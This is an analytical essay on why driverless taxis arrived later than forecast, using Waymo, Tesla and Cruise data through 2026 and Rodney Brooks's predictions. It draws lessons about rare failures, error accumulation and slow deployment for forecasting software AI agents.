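Waymo also missed its forecast of a million trips a day. In February 2026, about four years after the date it had forecast, the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, around 6 percent of the forecast. Waymo had a working product when it made this forecast and still overestimated how fast it could expand.

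### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American service. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that it was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October, with another 15 listed as next. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Its cars have now driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's all-time total is less than the country drives in an average hour.

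The most recent count of rides comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services in the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, roughly 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than in September 2025. But rides over the whole third quarter were 3 percent lower than in the second, and 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard.

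Waymo kept its cars off freeways during part of the summer dip. It stopped using them in May after several safety incidents and started to return at the end of July. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered its cars off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

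Waymo keeps the size of its fleet secret (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but an outside estimate that Brooks cites put it at about 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025. Alphabet reports Waymo's finances as part of a division that includes several other businesses. According to Hong, that division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The service exists as a product, but these figures don't show whether it can pay for itself.

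Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. The company had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in early September 2026, when it launched the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Musk had forecast more than a million robotaxis for 2020. By November the company was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. It also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with drivers supervising the cars.

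Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its car without a steering wheel was years away. That car, the Cybercab, was carrying passengers eight months later. The service is still limited, but Brooks, who follows the industry closely, clearly underestimated Tesla's progress.

Amazon's Zoox also runs cars without steering wheels, in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In mid-2026 Brooks found that its San Francisco service area had grown but was still much smaller than Waymo's, and he considered the service "not really available to the public". In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was already comparable to Waymo in 2025. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest week that October. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities.

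A driverless service can also shut down after it launches. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first to offer regular driverless rides in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Someone scoring a forecast of "driverless taxis from several companies" in the summer of 2023 would therefore have reached a different verdict from someone scoring it in 2025.

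### Maps, remote helpers and people who close doors

A Waymo car drives itself only in areas the company has mapped in detail. Employees drive through each area to record its lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, and the car later compares what its sensors detect with this map. Throughout 2025, Brooks saw Waymos with people at the wheel between San Francisco and San Jose. That November the company announced driverless operation along the whole corridor, an area of 260 square miles.

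Waymo then lets riders in gradually. Service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa began earlier in 2026, but it wasn't open to anyone who downloaded the app until 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Service areas can grow quickly once the preparation is done. Within one week that month, the company added nearly 250 square miles across five regions (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). A mapped street is still an open environment, because a child or a mattress can end up in the road at any time, but the map and the service boundary keep the car out of many of the situations it would handle worst.

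People handle much of the rest, and Brooks divides them into three groups. Customer agents talk to riders. Remote assistants advise the car, for example by telling it to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left when it keeps trying to turn right. Field helpers go to the car. Waymo pays people around $20 through an app called Honk to do small jobs, such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Tow-truck operators use the same app to find cars with more serious problems.

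Brooks saw a car that probably needed such advice. In November 2025 a delivery truck was unloading a long pallet outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street with room for only one car to pass. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through, although the load stuck out from the side of the truck. He walked toward the car until it backed up, and had to do so twice more. After a pause the car turned partway round, stopped for a few seconds and drove back up the hill. Brooks infers that a remote assistant had pointed it in the right direction, though he couldn't confirm this.

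Whether we call the cars autonomous depends heavily on how often they need remote help. Brooks wrote that the companies don't publish the figure but that people believe cars need help "every few miles". The California data suggest a much lower rate. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or about 4 for every 100 rides, so at least 96 percent of rides had no such stop. The count may leave out questions that assistants answered while the car kept moving, but these would have to be about fifty times as common as the stops for cars to need help every four miles.

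However, the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from the second quarter to the third. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and the cars were entering new areas, where they may need more help. Still, if the number of stops keeps rising in proportion to the miles driven, Waymo will need more assistants as it expands.

### The power cut of December 2025

A low average rate of requests can hide a serious weakness, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on Saturday 20 December 2025. It spread across large parts of the city and turned off the traffic lights, and by nightfall stationary Waymos were blocking many busy intersections.

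Three days later, in a post that Brooks quotes, Waymo explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the requests came in "a concentrated spike", a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo then paused the service and had the cars pull over.

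A company can have enough remote assistants for occasional difficulties in different places and still have too few when one event causes the same difficulty everywhere. In California, remote assistance stops averaged about 73 an hour in the third quarter of 2026. If each took two minutes of an assistant's time and they were evenly spaced, two or three people could keep up. Brooks guesses that perhaps 1,000 Waymos were on the road during the power cut. If each had sent one request at the same moment, even 25 assistants would have needed 80 minutes to answer them all. The two-minute figure is an assumption, but the problem doesn't depend on it.

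A city full of taxis doesn't have this problem because each car has a human driver who can decide what to do. Even drivers who don't know the law on dark signals usually treat them as stop signs.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it would now give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross more decisively. Brooks describes this as removing a safety feature because there aren't enough people to support it. Waymo's explanation is also reasonable, because a car that blocks an ambulance while it waits for confirmation isn't safe either. The change should make the cars more autonomous, but we can't tell from the 7,000 crossings how many would have gone wrong without a person's confirmation.

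Waymo had already trained over 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, and it also promised to train more police officers and firefighters. Brooks objects that this gives extra work to the people who will be busiest in an earthquake. He reports that even after the software changes, Waymos caused jams lasting several hours across the north of the city on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to watch fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge.

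### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo could have met its dates by putting unsafe cars on the road, so we also need to know how safely its cars drive. The best published comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. They took Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and compared them with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road.

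Waymo's cars were in significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or left someone with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with injuries was 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types, and Waymo was not significantly worse in any of them.

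Most of the team worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, though other researchers can check the crash reports. A more basic limit is that the average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk people and people in old cars without automatic braking, so the result doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. Police reports also miss many human crashes, and any correction for this adds uncertainty. Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles of driving to show whether Waymo causes fewer of them.

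The study also covered ordinary streets, not freeways. The evidence is therefore strong for the service Waymo ran until early 2025, but it is of little use for judging the freeway driving that California stopped in November 2026.

More recent figures from California are encouraging but harder to interpret. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard could compare. The extra miles driven without passengers don't explain the improvement, because collisions per ride also fell by about 29 percent. But the collision counts include any contact, however slight, and people seldom report a scraped bumper, so there is no matching figure for human drivers.

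### Was the promise redefined?

Brooks's forecasts of January 2018 also covered driverless cars, which many executives were then promising within two or three years. The table shows how four of his forecasts about cars have turned out.

| Forecast by Brooks, 2018 | Date | What happened | How Brooks scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 | Had not happened by January 2024, because people could intervene |
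| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 | Looks eight years early, but people are "in the loop" |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by October 2026 | Called correct in mid-2026 |
| A major city reserves a substantial area for driverless cars | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | No city has done so | First part safe, second part "in grave danger" |

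Brooks predicted how slowly the service would spread much more accurately than the executives did. But his scores for the first two forecasts depend on his view that a car with remote assistants isn't driverless. If we judge the service by what riders experience, Waymo beat the date in the first forecast by a few months, provided a suburb counts as part of a major city, and the date in the second by about eight years.

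Brooks justifies this by arguing that the industry changed the meaning of "self-driving car". He says the term originally meant a car that needed no driver, on board or remote, and that people expected to own one. Now it means a taxi that works in certain places and can call for help. Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time, and Brooks wrote of it, "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS". He assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise.

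Tesla is the clearest example of the change from private cars to taxis. Since 2016 it has told buyers that their own cars would one day drive themselves. In October 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date, but described owners adding their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that such a car would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's taxis already operate. These zones mostly cover small parts of cities, and the taxis largely avoid highways. Even if Tesla meets the new date, it won't have delivered a car that can drive its owners wherever they want to go.

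Some forecasts were about taxi services from the start, though. Ford and Lyft were promising taxi fleets as early as 2016, and Brooks's 2018 forecasts were also about taxi services. Waymo delivered the kind of product Ford and Lyft had promised, but later and on a much smaller scale.

The dispute over remote assistance is partly about what counts as driving. Waymo wrote in 2024 that its remote assistants supply information or suggest a path, while the car's software stays in control and may reject the suggestion. On this view, an assistant is more like a passenger reading a sign aloud than a driver. SAE International makes the same distinction, although Brooks says that a car that relies on remote help falls short of SAE's level 4, which covers cars that drive themselves within set limits. But his own account of the original meaning excluded only a remote driver "offering control inputs",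 and choosing which way to turn is not the same as steering.

Riders now get what many of the promises described. Someone who orders a Waymo in San Francisco gets a car with no one in the driver's seat that drives to the destination, usually without a person advising it on the way. Brooks took two dozen such rides in 2025. He complained that he often waited longer than he would for an Uber, and that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely stopped right at his house. These shortcomings matter to someone who can't walk far, but the car is still driverless.

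Brooks has the better case about autonomy, because a car that needs help every 206 miles is largely but not fully autonomous. During the power cut, cars that could not get help from people blocked streets in a situation that human drivers manage.

He also argues that the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless taxis make money. The California figures make this doubtful if remote assistance is the only intervention counted. If each stop takes two minutes of a person's time, four stops per 100 rides come to about five seconds per ride, while a human driver is needed for the whole ride. Field helpers, cleaners and charging staff cost more than remote assistance, and the long distances the cars drive empty may too. Alphabet doesn't publish enough for outsiders to work out the total cost.

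In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his standard for one forecast, agreeing to count services with remote assistants towards the 50 cities, and still declared the forecast correct 18 months early. He will probably be right, but he called the result too soon. He expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of the year and thought it couldn't multiply them by five in 2027. But Waymo had 15 by October, triple its number at the start of 2026, and tripling again in 2027 would bring it to 45. The count also depends on what qualifies as a city. Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale are each among the 100 biggest US cities, and Waymo serves all three as part of Phoenix.

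## Why autonomy in open environments came late

In 1987, Brooks heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich (Brooks 2026, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*). Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public 33 years later. There are at least seven common explanations for delays like this. Some are about why the machines weren't ready, and others are about why people expected them too soon. The explanations also lead to different expectations for software agents, which have no physical body but often work in open environments too.

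### Rare situations

A machine that fails once in a thousand trials will get through most short tests without failing. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can set this chance to 5 percent to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so pn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

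Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, showing that a driverless car is no deadlier takes

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million clean miles are enough for them. That is why Waymo's record could show fewer injuries long before it could show anything about deaths.

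The calculation assumes we know nothing about the car except its mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody would develop a car without first gathering other evidence that it was safe, so the better question is how much the driving adds to that evidence. The calculation is also about proving a car is safe, not making it safe. Waymo opened its service long before it had driven 275 million miles. The 3/n rule therefore better explains why people remained unsure about the cars than why the cars came late.

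Rare situations also make a car harder to improve. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the example of a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. Engineers test it for a billion miles and perfectly fix every type of surprise they see.

If there are 100 equally common types of surprise, each occurs about ten times during the billion-mile test. The chance of missing any given type is about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will probably fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each occurs only once per 100 billion miles. The car still meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different types, so the engineers fix only 1 percent of the types. Afterwards the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Testing for ten times as long would raise this only to about 1.1 million. Both cars started with the same failure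 rate, so a forecaster who knew only that rate couldn't have told which one would soon be safe.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, wasn't certain in 2018 that real roads were like the second case, but he has since become more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, someone with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting, in which case the car should stop and then go. But if the pole isn't fixed to the ground, the person may be a construction worker, and the car should wait until the sign changes to "slow".

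*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains that most miles contain nothing from which a car could learn to be safer. If only one example in a million is useful, estimates of how to improve the car have at least a million times more variance when engineers train on every example than when they train on only the useful ones. To train on only those, engineers first have to find them, and they include near misses as well as crashes.

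Some failures aren't rare, though. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses, which are fairly common. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for them. A company doesn't need to prepare for every situation if its cars can detect trouble and request help from a person. Koopman considers remote assistants the industry's admission that it can't train for everything. He warns that they only help if the car can detect when it needs them, and that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations that weren't in its training data.

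Software agents will probably have a similar problem. Every company's files and habits are different, so an agent that has passed its tests will keep running into new kinds of trouble. Testing an agent is much cheaper than test-driving a car, since 3,000 runs without a failure can show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on tasks like those in the test. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Showing that an agent wipes a database less than once in a million tasks would take 3 million tasks that resemble its real work, without a single wipe.

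### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the job. The job then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 99 percent success per step, a 100-step job succeeds 37 percent of the time, and with 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for job length. If a machine gets each step right with probability p, the longest job it can complete with probability s has about ln s / ln p steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the longest job ten times as long.

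This could make steady progress look sudden to someone who counted only the vehicles that finished. If the chance of getting stuck was the same on every mile of DARPA's desert races, a vehicle that got stuck every 7 miles on average would almost never finish a 132-mile course. One that got stuck every 40 miles would finish about 4 percent of the time, and one that got stuck every 190 miles would finish half the time.

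The formula does not apply if the machine can notice and repair its errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference this makes with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

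They asked AI models for one move at a time and kept sampling answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same move. The right move then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 970,000. The table shows the chance of completing the whole job without an error.

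| Steps | One answer per step | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,048,575 | Practically zero | 34% | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes only about four answers per step on average, so the repair takes about four times as much computation as a single attempt. Meyerson and colleagues used fairly small models to complete the whole puzzle without an error.

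This worked under favourable conditions. The researchers had already divided the job into tiny steps, and the right move had to be the most likely answer at each one. The models' mistakes also had to be mostly independent, so the researchers discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a wrong format. The models voted before each disk was moved, so a wrong vote did no damage. Voting could also help a household robot choose how to pick up a glass, but it could not undo the damage if the robot dropped it.

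Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed, and most got the first total right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth word, even the best model told to answer without reasoning first had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers, these models made more mistakes later. The planted mistakes had little effect on models that reasoned before answering. *LEAD* (2026) also found that AI models lose accuracy quickly over long sequences of easy steps, and that dividing up the task is essential for keeping them stable.

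Accumulating errors explain little of the delay in driverless cars, because a car that drifts slightly to the left can steer back. The explanation fits household robots better, because they often can't undo a mistake. It also suggests that software agents will improve quickly at work where tests catch mistakes early, as in much of programming, and more slowly at work where nobody discovers a mistake until the job is finished.

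### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". He thought this was because our ancestors had evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and moving feel easy only because we are so good at them. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Marvin Minsky's shorter version, "easy things are hard", to help explain why forecasters are overconfident.

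People who assume that jobs easy for them are easy for machines will expect household robots too soon. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected robots to do housework before a machine could score above 150 on an IQ test. Simon avoided this mistake in 1960, when he predicted that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in rough surroundings.

Erdil (2024) offers a more detailed version, which he calls speculative, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome is far too small to store the settings of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can only have shaped how the brain learns. It had the most time to do this, and the strongest selection pressure, for old skills that mattered for survival, such as moving around. People differ little in these skills, which we mistake for a sign that they are easy. Erdil suggests that machines will usually take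 over a job earlier if the best people are much better at it than typical people. By this rule, software engineering and mathematical research should be automated before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. If there were 1,000 tasks, with 250 in each of four groups (easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines), human difficulty would have no connection with machine difficulty. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If we leave out those 500 tasks, all the rest fit the paradox.

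Computer vision was also a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when machines got much better at recognizing objects. The main ideas behind this breakthrough already existed when Moravec wrote his book. Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task has fixed rules and whether a machine can quickly find out if its answer is right. A chess program can learn from millions of games because each has a clear result, but nobody can immediately grade millions of legal arguments.

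Narayanan's objection is strong against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, but weaker against Moravec's original claim. According to the forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, that claim was about how much computation perception and movement need. Still, the breakthrough in vision shows that a skill can stop being hard for machines quite suddenly. Driverless taxis took about eight more years to reach the public, so perception wasn't the only obstacle.

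On both accounts, agents should do well at programming and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work. The accounts differ about running a company. Erdil expects AI to take over substantial parts of senior management fairly early, because people vary so much in their ability to do it. Narayanan thinks it's a mistake to expect AI to be superhuman at running a company soon, because success in a closed game doesn't carry over to open-ended decisions.

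### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. Many of them felt that a working system was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel called this an illusion. He argued that researchers had solved many problems quickly, but that these were "just the simplest ones" and the "few" that remained were very hard.

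Dreyfus later used Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that every improvement in a program is progress along a continuous path to AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Forecasters go wrong when they treat a demonstration as a known fraction of the work. Suppose Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes as much work as the one before. Russell Ong, an industry manager quoted by Tech Brew, says carmakers have learned they need something closer to 99.997 percent, which is about four and a half nines. A car that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, so about 22 percent of the work would be done, rather than 90 percent. Even this estimate is too precise for a real forecast, because nobody knows whether every nine takes the same effort.

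Bar-Hillel himself made the opposite mistake. He claimed to have an almost complete proof that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He offered to find printed Russian sentences that any program available soon would fail to translate adequately. But Mitchell lists translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel was right that the early results didn't show the goal was near, but wrong to infer from the difficulty of the remaining work that it was out of reach.

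The first-step fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust a date based on a demonstration, but it isn't a way to find the right date. Computer chess did progress from weak programs to a world champion, though it took much longer than Simon and Newell expected. To predict a date for a software agent, we would need to know what its successful demonstrations left out. If it booked a flight on a simple website, the remaining problems might just be more websites like the first, or they might include a different kind of problem, such as knowing when the traveller would rather not go.

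Bar-Hillel also worried that if a program translated 95 percent of sentences correctly and made every sentence read smoothly, readers might not notice which ones were wrong. He preferred rough output that left the doubtful choices to a human editor. An agent that writes a polished report with one invented figure creates the same problem, because the style doesn't help a reviewer find the error.

### No agreed measure of autonomy

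Moore could count the components on a chip, but forecasters of driverless cars had no comparable series, and the figures they did have can't be joined into one. Liu and Feng cite California's report for 2021, in which test drivers in the cars took control about once every 50,000 miles. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance once every 206 miles in 2026. These are different events, so plotting both figures on one graph would wrongly suggest that the cars had become more than 200 times worse.

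The required level was just as unclear. Liu and Feng report that commentators wanted driverless cars to be anywhere from 2 to 100 times safer than human drivers. Even if everyone had agreed that safety was doubling every two years, cars would have met the highest requirement about 11 years after the lowest. Deaths per mile is a clear measure, but estimating it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so nobody could have plotted it for an early test fleet.

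Forecasters of autonomy relied on judgement partly because they had no measure to extrapolate from. That doesn't explain why they were too early, since they could just as easily have been too late. Forecasts can also be wrong when a measure exists. The RAND panel, for example, badly underestimated population growth.

Software agents are easier to measure, and researchers have begun to define their reliability more precisely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes scores for four properties. To measure consistency, researchers run each task several times, estimate the success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts scores 0, one that succeeds on 90 percent scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, because its results never vary. Robustness is the agent's success rate when something goes wrong, such as a tool breaking, compared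 with its normal rate. Predictability measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Safety measures how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that agents which act on outside systems should be tested for how well they recover. It warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks and judges. These measures are too new to show a long-term trend, and an employer can't use them to work out what score a job needs. An accountant and an accountant's assistant might need very different levels of the same property.

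### Incentives and selection

A founder who promises a robot next year can usually raise money more easily than one who promises it in 20 years. Researchers have similar incentives. Bar-Hillel (1959) complained that machine translation researchers had fooled themselves and the agencies that funded them. The agencies turned down partly automatic systems that were already feasible because they were waiting for a complete one "just around the corner".

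Brooks makes the same complaint about today's technology companies, which he accuses of manipulating capital markets through their promises. Such promises can attract money much faster than engineers can fulfil them. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, but a year later nearly every AI advertisement he saw on them was about agents.

The earliest forecasts make the best headlines, so the most widely quoted forecasts would be too early even if nobody exaggerated. Suppose ten experts guess when a machine will arrive, and their guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of five years. The earliest guess will then be nearly eight years too early on average. Mitchell cites a 2015 Guardian article predicting that readers would be permanent "backseat" drivers from 2020, and a 2016 Business Insider article predicting 10 million self-driving cars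 by then.

But incentives and selection can't explain every forecast that was too early. Gordon and Helmer's experts were answering questionnaires, not looking for investors, and the report gave their median answer, not the boldest one. Their date for household robots was still decades too early. Chip makers also have reasons to promise fast progress, yet their forecasts did much better. One reason may be that customers can soon check whether a chip has as many components as its maker promised, while people can keep promising autonomy for years by changing what they mean by it.

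Sceptics have incentives too. Brooks has a reputation for challenging hype, and his company sells a competing kind of robot. But his forecasts about driverless cars have been much more accurate than those of the executives he criticizes, so we can't judge whether he is wrong from his motives alone.

Companies that sell agents have the same reasons to announce early dates as companies that sold driverless cars, so it makes sense to give a seller's date less weight than one from somebody with nothing to gain. But we can't tell from the incentive alone how many years to add, and a seller may know things about its next product that outsiders don't.

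### Law, cost and scaling up

The explanations above mostly concern the time before a machine works. Brooks argues that forecasters also underestimate what happens afterwards, because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Time it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to today's language models |
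| Hype spreads | No general figure, but about a year in his example | AI agents in advertisements on buses |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Domestic electricity |

Businesses adopt a new product slowly because they have to change how they work before they can use it, and many wait to see how it works for others. After a breakthrough, though, improvements may appear every six months, and people assume that everything else will move at the same speed. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes an idea he had contributed to robotics 40 years earlier, which took about 30 years to start becoming practical.

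Narayanan gives another example, the 40 years electric power took to replace steam in factories. He concludes, more hopefully than Brooks, that when technologies spread slowly, governments and workers have time to prepare even if nobody predicted the breakthrough, though he thinks they usually waste that time.

Brooks chose his examples himself, and the length of each delay depends on where he starts counting. Some products have spread much faster. France's free telephone terminals caught on within six years, because the state paid for them and subscribers didn't have to reorganize a business. Brooks also admits he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its launches, by his count 38 percent a year for eight years. When a reader suggested generative AI might spread in 10 years instead of 20 to 50, he replied that people had thought the same about all of his earlier examples. His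 reply is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the speed of adoption never changes.

Law also delayed driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock note that California required a trained driver behind the wheel of autonomous cars on public roads. KTVU reported that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026, citing a hazard. Waymo had already kept its cars off them for part of the summer after several safety incidents. That order was partly a response to unreliable machines, so we shouldn't count law as a completely separate cause of the delay.

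Cost is a more independent reason. A household robot has to compete with human cleaners, who already know how to climb stairs, and a driverless taxi company has to buy each car before that car can earn fares. Brooks says Waymo is now licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which is still tiny compared with the number of cars there.

Brooks agrees that copying software costs nothing, but he still expects new software to take 20 years or more to reach mass use. If he is right, agents could be capable of a job long before most employers let them do it. A forecast that agents will be able to do the job by 2030 could then be right, even if a forecast that they will replace most people who do it by then is badly wrong.

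### How software agents differ from robots

Software agents have several advantages over robots, so they could arrive sooner than the history of driverless cars suggests. Each advantage depends on the kind of work.

An agent can often retry a task easily. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run tests on five versions of a program, but a client with five different legal opinions may not know which is right. The attempts may also all fail for the same reason, such as the agent misreading the instructions. Some work, such as negotiating with a customer on the phone, allows only one attempt.

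Many of an agent's errors can be undone, unlike an injury to a pedestrian, because a company can keep old versions of its files and restore them. But an agent can also send money to a criminal or publish private records, and restoring a backup won't undo either. Even a reversible error becomes permanent if nobody notices it until the old versions are gone. Companies can reduce the risk by making the agent ask for approval before it does anything irreversible, but this makes it less autonomous.

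Agents and robots both run on software, so all copies of either can receive the same improvement at once. Waymo, for example, began updating its whole fleet after the power cut in San Francisco. Updates don't always work, though, as in the case of the school buses. The advantage of agents is that a new copy needs computing power but no new car. Identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so they can all fail together when one unusual event affects them all, just as Waymo's cars all requested help on the same evening.

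People can also rebuild an agent's surroundings more easily than they can rebuild a city. Translation programs struggled to tell whether a full stop ended a sentence or did something else, such as marking an abbreviation. In 1960, Bar-Hillel suggested that the typist entering the text could mark the difference with almost no loss of speed. Similarly, an office can now give an agent structured records instead of scanned letters, and a practice copy of its database instead of the real one. This turns part of an open environment into a closed one, as mining companies did for their trucks.

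Rebuilding an office to suit an agent works only for the things the office controls. Customers will still write unclear letters, other companies will redesign their websites without warning, and fraudsters will look for whatever confuses the agent. Rebuilding also takes work from the people who know how the office runs, and they may need years to agree on which exceptions to its rules matter.

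## Controlled tests of AI agents and the trends drawn from them

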